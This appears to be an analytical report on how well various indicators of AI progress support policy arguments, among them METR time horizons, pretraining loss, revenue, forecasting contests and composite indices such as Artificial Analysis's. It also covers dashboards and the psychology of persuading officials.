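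It doesn't rule out Lewis's version, because OpenAI was the first to release reasoning models and new benchmarks that favored reasoning would have helped it most. Other evidence suggests that those models really were much better at something. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after their first stage of training, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149. If those scores are on Epoch AI's scale, the difference equals nearly three years of progress at the pre-2024 rate, though OpenAI released the two systems only 11 months apart. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

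METR estimates that GPT-4 already had a time horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so the trend since then depends mainly on the longer tasks. On the revised tasks, time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 131 days over the whole period since 2023. A seam between short and long tasks can't easily explain this faster growth. However, this evidence is limited because GPT-4 was close to the seam and there are few systems in either period.

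High correlations between the indicators can't settle the dispute. Systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and the logarithm of METR's time horizons correlates closely with Epoch AI's index. A real common ability would produce those correlations, but so would training aimed at all the benchmarks at once. A high correlation is also weak evidence of how large the gaps between systems are, since systems' ranks alone correlate at about 0.97 with their index scores, and whether progress has accelerated depends on the size of those gaps.

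The most likely explanation is that AI systems did improve unusually fast at reasoning in 2024, and the new tests made the change look larger and more general than it was. Officials should count the bends in the two trends as little more than one piece of evidence. The evidence that AI systems have been improving overall is much stronger, because a changing mix of tests can't easily explain why newer systems beat older ones on the same tests.

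### Pretraining loss

AI developers first train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions or solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct next piece of text a probability p, the loss for that piece is −log p, and developers average these losses over the whole test. Perplexity expresses the same information as e raised to the power of the loss, when the logarithm is natural. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

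Loss has different weaknesses from the benchmarks. It involves no human completion times, pass marks or choice of tasks, and it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning in which companies train models for benchmark-like work. In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss record to encourage shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the need for these standards was urgent enough to outweigh what competitors might learn.

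In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

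The steep part covers less than a year and few models. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a fairly ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A company catching up after a delay can improve very quickly for a while without having become permanently faster. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not an established fact.

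The data may also contain errors. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures don't correct for this. That change came too early to cause the bend in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely.

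The test set also comes from OpenAI's own code, so this indicator again measures programming, although it appears very different. It provides little evidence about progress in medicine or office work.

Loss doesn't show the acceleration of 2024 either. It changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while capability index scores and time horizons rose rapidly. Time horizons measured without written reasoning also grew slowly. Together, these results suggest that most progress in those years came after pretraining. The indicators diverge because they measure different stages of development, so the divergence is more informative than another rising trend would have been.

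Anthropic released its own curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and its loss also falls over time. That helps to show that OpenAI isn't a special case, but outsiders can't compare the loss levels because companies divide text differently and test on different data. Outsiders can't easily verify the levels either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to ordinary text with a Z in it. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might require them to inspect the training data and methods.

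### Compute, revenue and forecasting

Training compute for the largest systems has recently grown roughly three- to fivefold a year, according to published estimates. Outsiders can partly check this from chip sales, power supply and the size of data centers, but companies disclose less than they used to. Errors in these estimates don't come from benchmark design, so the estimates are useful in principle as a separate indicator. However, compute is an input, and its growth doesn't show that the systems are better.

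Revenue measures what customers spend on AI products. Customers may pay for a product that disappoints them, but they are unlikely to spend more on it year after year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

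Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the combined revenue. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If Anthropic has a quarter of the combined revenue and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows about 5.1-fold. Once Anthropic has half, the total grows 6.75-fold, even though neither company has sped up. The 2024 bend in Epoch AI's index also reflected one company's progress rather than a change across the industry.

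Forecasting contests also avoid the common problem of companies training their systems on the answers, because nobody knows the answers when the contestants make their predictions. The contest platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, and that the gap had been 20 points about a year before spring 2026.

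Wilson's result is among the best independent evidence of progress outside programming, and anyone can compare the forecasts with what later happened. But the result depends on which questions the organizers chose and who was on the human team. It also gives no natural estimate of a growth rate, because a gap can shrink from 20 points to almost nothing only once.

### Results from ordinary work

Mertens and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT, tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from a wide range of occupations. People who worked in those occupations gave more than 17,000 ratings of whether the results were good enough. On tasks that take three to four hours, AI succeeded about 50 percent of the time in mid-2024 and about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

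This result is in one respect more favorable to AI than METR's chart, on which the best time horizon in mid-2024 was well under an hour, but it shows more gradual progress. A rise from 50 to 65 percent adds 0.62 to the log-odds of success. On METR's tasks, each doubling in task length lowers the log-odds by about 0.6, so the same gain would mean the time horizon doubled once in about 15 months. This conversion is rough, because success depended much less on task length in the workers' ratings.

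Workers can judge a business letter better than any automatic score can, but they can be too generous. Someone who doesn't check the figures may accept a fluent report that gets one wrong. The tasks these workers rated were also limited to text, and they judged whether a result met a minimum standard, not whether it matched a professional's best work. Still, ratings by people outside the AI companies don't share the errors of automatic scoring, and they also show clear improvement.

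METR's randomized trial in early 2025 measured something closer to economic value, the time programmers took to finish their work. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI tools. The programmers were 19 percent slower with the tools, and because the assignment was random, the tools probably caused the difference.

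METR's follow-up gave a better result for newer tools, but METR now considers the method unreliable, partly because AI has become useful. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Those tasks would probably have shown the largest savings, so the follow-up likely understates how much time AI saves. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes.

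The bias in this follow-up is the opposite of the one critics suspect in benchmarks. If an indicator that probably understates progress and one that probably overstates it both show improvement, that is stronger evidence that AI is improving than improvement on two benchmarks would be.

OpenAI has data on even more realistic work, the research tasks that its employees give to agents. In November 2026, it estimated that in October agents had completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If success depends on task length as it does on METR's tasks, the 50% time horizon doubled about 1.7 times in those seven months, or about once every four months. On the same assumption, the horizon in October was only about two and a half hours, far below the 12 hours that METR measured on its own tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 eight months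 earlier.

That estimate supports critics of the chart's level more than critics of its slope. It doesn't quite contradict Naam, who found slow growth in OpenAI's internal figures between June and October, because much of the gain could have come before June. But both calculations are uncertain, because employees may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and only OpenAI can see how the tasks have changed.

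### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed look inside a company is METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. METR staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's AI for free for the work.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed may not be fully independent of the other indicators, because the main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Any fault in Epoch AI's method, including the one Lewis suspects, could affect this number too.

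The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may train its models less closely toward benchmarks than its competitors do.

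Conclusions about the trend depend heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with several sets of models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a leap followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well. Outsiders can redraw the graph, but they can't test the unreleased models needed to decide between the explanations.

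The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was getting the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024. On this view, each company sped up once, at different times, and the leading edge of the industry did not speed up twice.

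METR may well have had evidence against this, since it based its conclusions largely on material that Anthropic redacted. METR disclosed how much was missing, which gives readers some reason to trust it, but they can't use a measurement they haven't seen as an independent check.

There is also a documented case of the public version giving a different impression from the private one. Anthropic wrote in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

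Asking employees is a poor substitute for such data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and concluded that Anthropic's survey of its staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and because of how the company framed the questions. Such impressions can also be very wrong, as they were for the programmers who thought AI had sped them up in early 2025.

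### What outsiders can check

| Indicator | Source of the data | Likely error | Recent result | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons in other fields | Benchmark authors, METR | Rough human times, tasks that suit AI | Most double every 2 to 6 months | Mostly |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, ability shared across benchmarks | Benchmark authors, Epoch AI | Changing mix of benchmarks | Growth nearly doubled in 2024 | Yes, for public systems |
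| Pretraining loss, errors in predicting text | OpenAI, Anthropic | Small test set, omits later training | OpenAI's fell seven times faster in 2026 | No |
| Training compute, calculations used | Companies, outside estimates | Undisclosed training runs | Three- to fivefold growth a year | Partly |
| Revenue, what customers pay | Companies, press | Prices, changing market shares | Eightfold annual rate in 2026 | Partly |
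| Forecasting contests, accuracy about future events | Metaculus | Choice of questions and opponents | Near-tie with professionals | Yes |
| Workers' ratings of text-based tasks | MIT researchers | Generous ratings | About 65 percent success on tasks of 3 to 4 hours | Partly |
| Productivity trials, time saved by programmers | METR | Missing tasks and developers | Slower in early 2025, probably faster a year later | Partly |
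| OpenAI's internal tasks | OpenAI | Employees change what they hand over | 46 percent success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | No |
| Assessment of Anthropic, speed of research progress | METR, Anthropic | Same method as the Epoch index | About twice the earlier rate | Very little |

The indicators closest to real work and to the newest systems tend to be the hardest to check, and those that anyone can check rely mostly on public tests. An advocate who switches from benchmarks to company data gets more realistic evidence, but readers have to trust the company that reports it. Forecasting contests come closest to avoiding both problems, but they cover only one narrow skill.

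### Withdrawing the METR chart

Suppose METR found a fatal mistake in its chart and withdrew it. The time horizons measured in other fields would still hold if the mistake was in METR's tasks, but not if it was in the method. Some of the four claims that a policy can need would lose little support, while others would lose most of it.

Without METR's chart, the claim that AI capability is rising would still be very secure. It would hold even if an official also rejected every benchmark and everything that AI companies published about themselves, because workers' ratings, forecasting contests and probably the productivity trials would still show improvement, and their likely errors have little in common. A government that wants to set up a testing institute because AI is improving doesn't need the chart to justify it.

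Without the chart, Sanders could still say that AI is advancing faster than Congress usually acts. In roughly a year, AI forecasters closed nearly all of a large gap with professionals, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of task in seven months. But he could not replace "doubling every seven months" with another figure of the same type, because the remaining indicators are measured in index points, losses and success rates, which nobody can reliably convert into one another.

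Some arguments about the rate also require progress to be accelerating, which would be harder to show. Epoch AI's index starts rising faster in April 2024, METR's chart does so in October 2024, Anthropic's progress speeds up around October 2025, and OpenAI's loss starts falling faster in February 2026. Because these dates span almost two years, the changes may be separate events with separate causes, and some may be temporary, although people often cite them as confirmations of one acceleration. Even without METR's chart, an argument that depends on capability rising fast has decent support, but one that depends on the rise continuing to get faster has much less.

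Without METR's chart, claims about dates would be weakened most. The chart measures AI progress in human working time, so people can use it to ask when AI will handle a week or a month of work. A score of 170 on Epoch AI's index does not correspond to an amount of work. Neither does a level of loss, and Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Mertens and colleagues project that, if recent trends continue, AI will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally acceptable standard 80 to 95 percent of the time by 2029. But this projection rests on little more than a year of progress, and it concerns separate tasks of a few hours, not agents that run projects alone. Bengio's five-year date for human-level AI and Sequoia's forecast for 2037 would have almost no support left.

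The claim about harm would be as strong as before. Only the Anthropic assessment is relevant to it, because an AI company whose systems speed up their own development may have less time to notice and correct dangerous behavior. But even in that assessment, METR measured how fast the work was going. Evidence about whether the resulting systems would do damage has to come from other sources, such as tests of deception and records of actual incidents.

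## Do dashboards and composite indices hold up better?

Advocates who have several indicators can show them side by side in a dashboard or use a formula to merge them into one number, a composite index. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, justifies merging by noting that the human eye can't see more than three dimensions, so people with many indicators have to drop some or combine them. An index also limits the damage from one bad component, but critics can attack its formula as easily as they attack METR's tasks.

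### How the formula can pick the winner

The OECD and the European Commission's research center wrote the standard guide to these indices, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It divides the work into ten steps, which Mazziotta also teaches. The builder starts with a theory of what the index should measure, chooses data, fills gaps and checks how the indicators relate to each other. The builder then puts the indicators on a common scale and chooses how to weight and combine them. The last steps are to test how much the result depends on those choices, go back to the separate indicators, compare the index with other measures and decide how to present it.

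Scale and weights matter more than they seem to. Suppose AI system A scores 80 on a coding test and 50 on a test of office work, while system B scores 60 and 65. If coding has a weight of w, then

index = w × coding + (1 − w) × office work

With equal weights, A leads 65 to 62.5. But many more people do office work than write code, so an official worried about jobs could reasonably give coding only 30 percent of the weight. B then leads 63.5 to 59. The ranking reverses when coding's weight falls below 3/7, or about 43 percent.

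The scale can reverse it too. Suppose all the systems on the market score between 20 and 80 on coding but between 45 and 65 on office work. A common method, min-max scaling, sets the worst score on each test to 0 and the best to 100. This stretches the office test, on which the systems were close together, so B's small lead there becomes a huge one:

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
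| Equal weights, raw scores | **65.0** | 62.5 |
| 30 percent coding, raw scores | 59.0 | **63.5** |
| Equal weights, min-max scaling | 62.5 | **83.3** |
| Geometric mean of raw scores | **63.2** | 62.4 |

The geometric mean penalizes uneven results, so it shrinks A's lead without removing it. All four methods use the same test results. An honest index builder would publish the whole table. The handbook requires roughly this in its seventh step, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

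A composite index does limit the effect of one bad component. If a flaw inflates one test by 20 points and that test has a weight of 10 percent, the index is only two points too high. But averaging does not remove an error that the tests share.

### The end of Doing Business

From 2003 to 2019, the World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The last edition covered 190 economies. Each country's overall score was a simple average of its scores in ten areas, such as starting a business, getting electricity and paying taxes. Academics and campaign groups had criticized the method for years, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Global civil society achieves significant victory* (2021), but the World Bank had kept publishing the report.

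The World Bank scrapped its Doing Business index after an investigation found that its data had been manipulated. In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions, and the bank paused publication. According to the Conversable Economist's summary of the investigation, *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021), insiders under pressure from national governments had pushed the researchers to change their findings, and the researchers did. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports the finding that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, had applied pressure to have China ranked more favorably. Georgieva disputed this.

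The investigators found that changes in three of the ten areas had raised China's overall score by almost one point. Countries in the middle of the table had nearly equal scores, so this moved China from 85th place to 78th. Small changes to the components could therefore give governments the better rank they wanted.

On September 16, 2021, the World Bank (2021) discontinued its Doing Business report, saying that trust in its research was vital. The known irregularities concerned four countries in two editions. Correcting those figures would have left most of the other data intact, so the evidence was fairly robust. The public ranking was not robust, because nobody could be sure which other countries' positions had been negotiated. The bank's replacement, Business Ready, scores countries by topic and has no overall ranking.

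### An AI index with nine versions in 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that developers and business customers use to compare AI systems. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version as a weighted average of nine tests in four equal categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities. It also lists every earlier version. There were nine in the first eleven months of 2026, counting minor updates, and the same AI systems received very different scores from one to the next:

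| AI system | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 (version 3.0) | 48 (version 4.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 (version 3.0) | 49 (version 4.0) |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 (version 4.0) | 55 (version 4.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 (version 4.0) | 46 (version 4.1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1) | 51 (version 4.3) |

The first two rows show a reversal like the one in the worked example. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) showed Gemini 3 Pro three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Two months later, Gemini was one point behind, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Artificial Analysis had replaced three tests, which VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* described as staples of AI companies' marketing.

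In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight in its index to tasks that AI agents carry out over many steps. After the change, GPT-5.5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by nine points, up from three in the scores listed in *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

On September 4, version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis index put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Artificial Analysis replaced two more tests, and the systems tied at 53. On one of the new tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0 percent. The test has a weight of 10 percent, so that lead adds 0.7 points on the index. Claude Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, so shifting enough weight from one of these two tests to the other would put either system first.

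The choice of scale can also change how much a test result affects the index. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other, and the formula converts the range from 500 to 2,500 into a score from 0 to 100. A lead of 200 Elo points therefore becomes 10 points on the test and, because the test has a weight of 15 percent, 1.5 points on the index. If the company had chosen a range half as wide, the same lead would be worth three points on the index. In September, only two points separated the leaders from the third-placed system.

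Artificial Analysis had good reasons for most of these changes. It dropped tests that the best systems had saturated, and it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from about 20 percent in June to 45 percent in September. The higher weight makes the index harder to game, but outsiders can check less of it. Artificial Analysis also wrote that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major releases, then brought some forward because systems were improving so fast. Both decisions seem sensible, but the timing of an update can determine which system ranks first.

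The index is a reasonable way to rank systems within one version, but it fails as a record of progress across versions unless someone recalculates old scores by the new method. The best published score fell from 73 to 50 between November and January and from 63 to 53 between August and September, while AI systems were getting better. Even within one version, the date of a score can matter. Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that the company freezes the Elo rating it uses in the official total, while the rating on its web page can change later.

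### The case for a dashboard

In 2008, French president Nicolas Sarkozy asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress. Their 2009 report argued against relying on GDP alone, and also against replacing it with another all-purpose number. It noted that a driver needs to know both the car's speed and how much fuel is left, and that a meter combining the two into one value would be useless. The commission applied this mainly to sustainability. A country can raise its present well-being by using up what later generations will need, and an index that combined present well-being with sustainability would hide this.

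The same objection applies to any single index of AI risk. If AI systems became more dangerous while companies' safeguards improved, the index might not move, and an official relying on it would miss both developments.

The commission did not reject composite indices entirely, and it wanted statistical offices to publish the data people would need to build their own. It also knew that dashboards often fail. Insee, France's national statistics institute, explained that many existing dashboards contained too many indicators of too many kinds. It summed up the commission's remedy as parsimony and rationality, meaning a manageable number of indicators in a coherent order.

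Climate scientists have built a dashboard that meets both demands. Since 2023, a large international team has published the Indicators of Global Climate Change every year, using methods close to those of the IPCC, whose reports come out years apart. The indicators track each step from greenhouse gas emissions to the concentration of those gases in the air, the extra energy they trap, and the resulting warming. The 2025 edition put the global temperature in 2024 at 1.52°C above its preindustrial level, of which human activity accounted for 1.36°C. Natural variation, including a recent El Niño, explains most of the difference. Someone who saw only the temperature record might have mistaken one hot year for faster long-term warming, or a cooler year after it for a recovery.

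AI researchers can copy the format of a climate dashboard more easily than the logic behind it. If climate indicators disagreed, scientists could use physics to work out where to look for the mistake. AI has no comparable theory, so an AI dashboard is closer to a collection of separate readings.

### What a dashboard costs

The commission conceded that dashboards lack the single headline figure that made GDP so successful, but readers tend to pick one themselves. The 2025 climate indicators included an estimate that the world could emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. At about 42 billion tonnes a year, that is roughly three years of emissions, and "three years left" became the headline. The remaining budget is a poor basis for a durable argument because it is among the indicators that depend most on assumptions.

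A dashboard also lets people quote whichever part suits them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the review of AI research that Bengio chairs, includes studies in which AI made software developers 20 to 30 percent faster and METR's trial in which it made them 19 percent slower. It also gives two figures for the compute that the largest training runs might use by 2030, one 125 times as much as now and the other about 3,000 times. The larger figure is what five years of fivefold annual growth would produce, while the smaller one comes from forecasts and equals three years of such growth. Both figures belong in a careful review, but advocates on opposite sides could each quote one correctly.

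Opponents can single out a dashboard's weakest panel. The Safety Report's main chart of test scores includes SWE-bench Verified, and a month after the report came out, METR found that benchmark's automatic tests too lenient. The chart's general message holds because it has three other benchmarks, but a critic can use the one flawed panel to cast doubt on the rest.

Someone also has to keep each panel up to date. The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. METR shortened its doubling-time estimate in January, and the report still gave the old figure when it came out on February 3.

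### How four AI reports present the trend

The Safety Report relies on METR's chart more than any other major official or semi-official report does. It plots METR's 80 percent time horizons and mentions the seven-month doubling at least four times. Its other indicators include science and mathematics benchmarks, training compute, company revenue, the number of users and surveys of forecasters. The Safety Report warns that a single metric can't easily capture AI's capabilities, and that METR's tasks leave out the incomplete information and coordination problems of real work.

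But their most specific forecast comes from METR alone. If the trend continues, they write, AI systems will complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They add that forecasts for other fields are scarce. The example below uses their starting point of 30 minutes, dated to December 2025, and assumes that the 80 percent time horizon grows as fast as the 50 percent one:

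| Doubling time | 80 percent time horizon in December 2029 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 58 hours, or about seven working days |
| 131 days (METR's revised estimate since 2023) | About 1,140 hours, or nearly seven months of work |

So one revision changes the answer from days to months, and none of the report's other indicators can show which answer is better. The report partly solves this with four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats all four as plausible. The scenarios express the uncertainty more honestly than a band around METR's line would, although even the description of stalled progress cites METR's paper.

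The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, presents results from the government institute's own tests. In cybersecurity, AI systems completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. The institute also calculated time horizons for its cybersecurity tasks, as METR does for software, and found that they doubled every eight months.

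This number also became outdated quickly. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that its 80 percent time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which raises the yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the new trend. The institute shows 50 percent and 95 percent bands for each system, calls its task collection narrow, and says that the trend is neither a prediction nor a law.

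The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, first published in June 2025, are the least like METR's chart. Experts rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity, social interaction and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels with written descriptions, and the fifth is roughly full human ability. The first ratings were all at level 2 or 3 and described the systems of late 2024, so they don't depend on METR's chart. An official can understand the levels without knowing statistics, and the scales cover abilities that most benchmarks don't test. But the indicators express uncertainty only in words, and five levels are too coarse to show how fast AI is improving, because a system could get much better at programming and stay at the same level.

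Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly collection of several hundred pages on research, benchmarks, investment, laws and public opinion. The editors take most of the data from other organizations and usually print benchmark results as single values rather than ranges. The 2025 edition came out a few weeks after METR's chart but used results from METR's RE-Bench tasks instead. With two hours per task, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the AI. Because that comparison gives no doubling time, opponents have had no single number to refute.

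| Report | Main indicators | How it states uncertainty | Reliance on METR's chart | Evidence that officials used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Benchmarks, time horizons, compute, forecasts | Caveats, expert disagreement, four scenarios | High for forecasts, low otherwise | Governments commissioned and promoted it |
| Frontier AI Trends Report | The institute's own tests | Statistical bands, caveats | Same method, separate data | A government body wrote it |
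| OECD AI Capability Indicators | Expert ratings on nine scales | Written descriptions | None | Similar categories appear in the Safety Report |
| Stanford AI Index | Other organizations' data | Mostly caveats | None in 2025, but used other METR data | Its editors say governments use it |

The last column contains little evidence. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the Safety Report would inform discussions at a summit in India, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* introduces the report to the public and names Australia's representative on the advisory panel. The OECD scenarios in the Safety Report mention gaps in creativity, problem solving and social interaction, which closely match the OECD's scales, so one official document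 has probably shaped another. This evidence shows that officials wanted the reports and had access to them, but not that the reports changed any decision.

Newspapers, at least, chose their own lead chart from the Safety Report. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeated the seven-month doubling and the forecasts for 2027 and 2030. The public therefore still got METR's number through coverage of a balanced review, a few days after METR had revised it.

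### One lead chart with separate support

A compromise is to lead with one memorable chart and add two or three measures that other people produced using different methods. The chart attracts attention, and the other measures can still support the argument if the chart proves unreliable. To argue that AI is improving quickly, an advocate could lead with METR's chart and add the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity results, professional forecasters' shrinking lead over AI, and workers' ratings of AI's answers.

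The institute's results match METR's most closely. Its doubling time is 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with METR's 4.3 months since 2023, and METR's task writers had no influence on it. But both organizations measure difficulty by human working time, so a flaw in that measure would affect both results. The forecasting contests and workers' ratings are less precise but don't depend on working time, so an advocate should include at least one of them.

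The mixed format doesn't make forecast dates more reliable. The Safety Report includes many other indicators alongside its forecast for 2030, but none of them could replace METR's trend as the basis for that forecast. An advocate who needs a date should present it as one scenario among several.

A composite index makes a poor lead chart. Its units mean nothing to most people, and a routine update can make progress look like decline, as Artificial Analysis's scores show. The index can still serve as supporting evidence if the advocate names the version and compares only systems scored with that version.

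The IPCC tried something close to the mixed format in 2001, when it featured the hockey stick chart alongside other evidence of warming. Critics still attacked the chart, but the other evidence helped the National Research Council in its later review. An advocate who uses the mixed format can reasonably expect a similar result. Fair reviewers will have other evidence to consider, but hostile ones can still show only the lead chart. Putting the supporting measures in the same image would help a little, since a screenshot would then include them.

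## Do officials find several indicators more persuasive than one?

The calculations with Bayes' theorem showed that three independent indicators should persuade an official more than one does. Psychology experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether they actually do, because most experiments on the number of arguments used students or consumers, and most experiments with officials tested something slightly different.

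### More arguments or better ones

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had undergraduates read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for a new comprehensive exam at their university. Some students read that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years, after they had left. According to Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) in *“Top 10” reasons*, students who would have to take the exam found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine weak ones, while the others found the nine weak arguments more persuasive.

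Petty and Cacioppo found that adding three weak arguments to three strong ones increased agreement among students with nothing at stake, who apparently used the number of arguments as a shortcut, but not among students who would be affected. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people learn to associate long messages with strong cases and then treat length as a sign of strength. Ten charts might therefore impress a legislative aide who skims a briefing between meetings, but not one who has to draft the bill.

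These results are little evidence of which indicators an official would find strong. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out that Petty and Cacioppo defined a strong message by its effect, as one that produces mostly favorable thoughts when people think about it, so it is not very surprising that strong messages persuade people who think about them.

More arguments can also help in serious decisions. An article from the Rotman School of Management describes a mock trial in which each side made one, four or seven arguments. The more arguments the prosecution made, the guiltier participants judged the defendant, and more arguments helped the defense too.

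### How a weaker item can lower the total

Advocates tend to include everything that supports their case. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) found in seven studies that this can backfire. In the first, they recruited 54 American consumers online. Twelve acted as sellers and chose whether to add one free song to a package of an iPod and a cover. Eleven added the song to make the package seem more valuable. The other participants each saw only one version of the package and said what they would pay. They offered $242 on average without the song and $177 with it.

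That difference is about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for such a small change. But only 42 people named a price, so the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about $5 to $125.

The buyers seem to have averaged the items instead of adding them up. A simple version of the averaging model treats a person's starting opinion as one more item:

judgment = (starting opinion + sum of the item ratings) / (number of items + 1)

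Suppose an official starts from a neutral 5 on a ten-point scale and rates the evidence in a briefing:

| Evidence in the briefing | Sum of ratings | Judgment under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator rated 9 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Three indicators rated 9 | 27 | 8.0 |
| One rated 9 and two rated 6 | 21 | 6.5 |

If an official averages the strength of the indicators, adding two more makes the argument more persuasive when they are as good as the first, but less persuasive when they are merely decent. By Bayes' theorem, even weak evidence should raise belief slightly if it is independent and favorable. An official who averages would therefore penalize an advocate for adding decent indicators, even though they provide more information.

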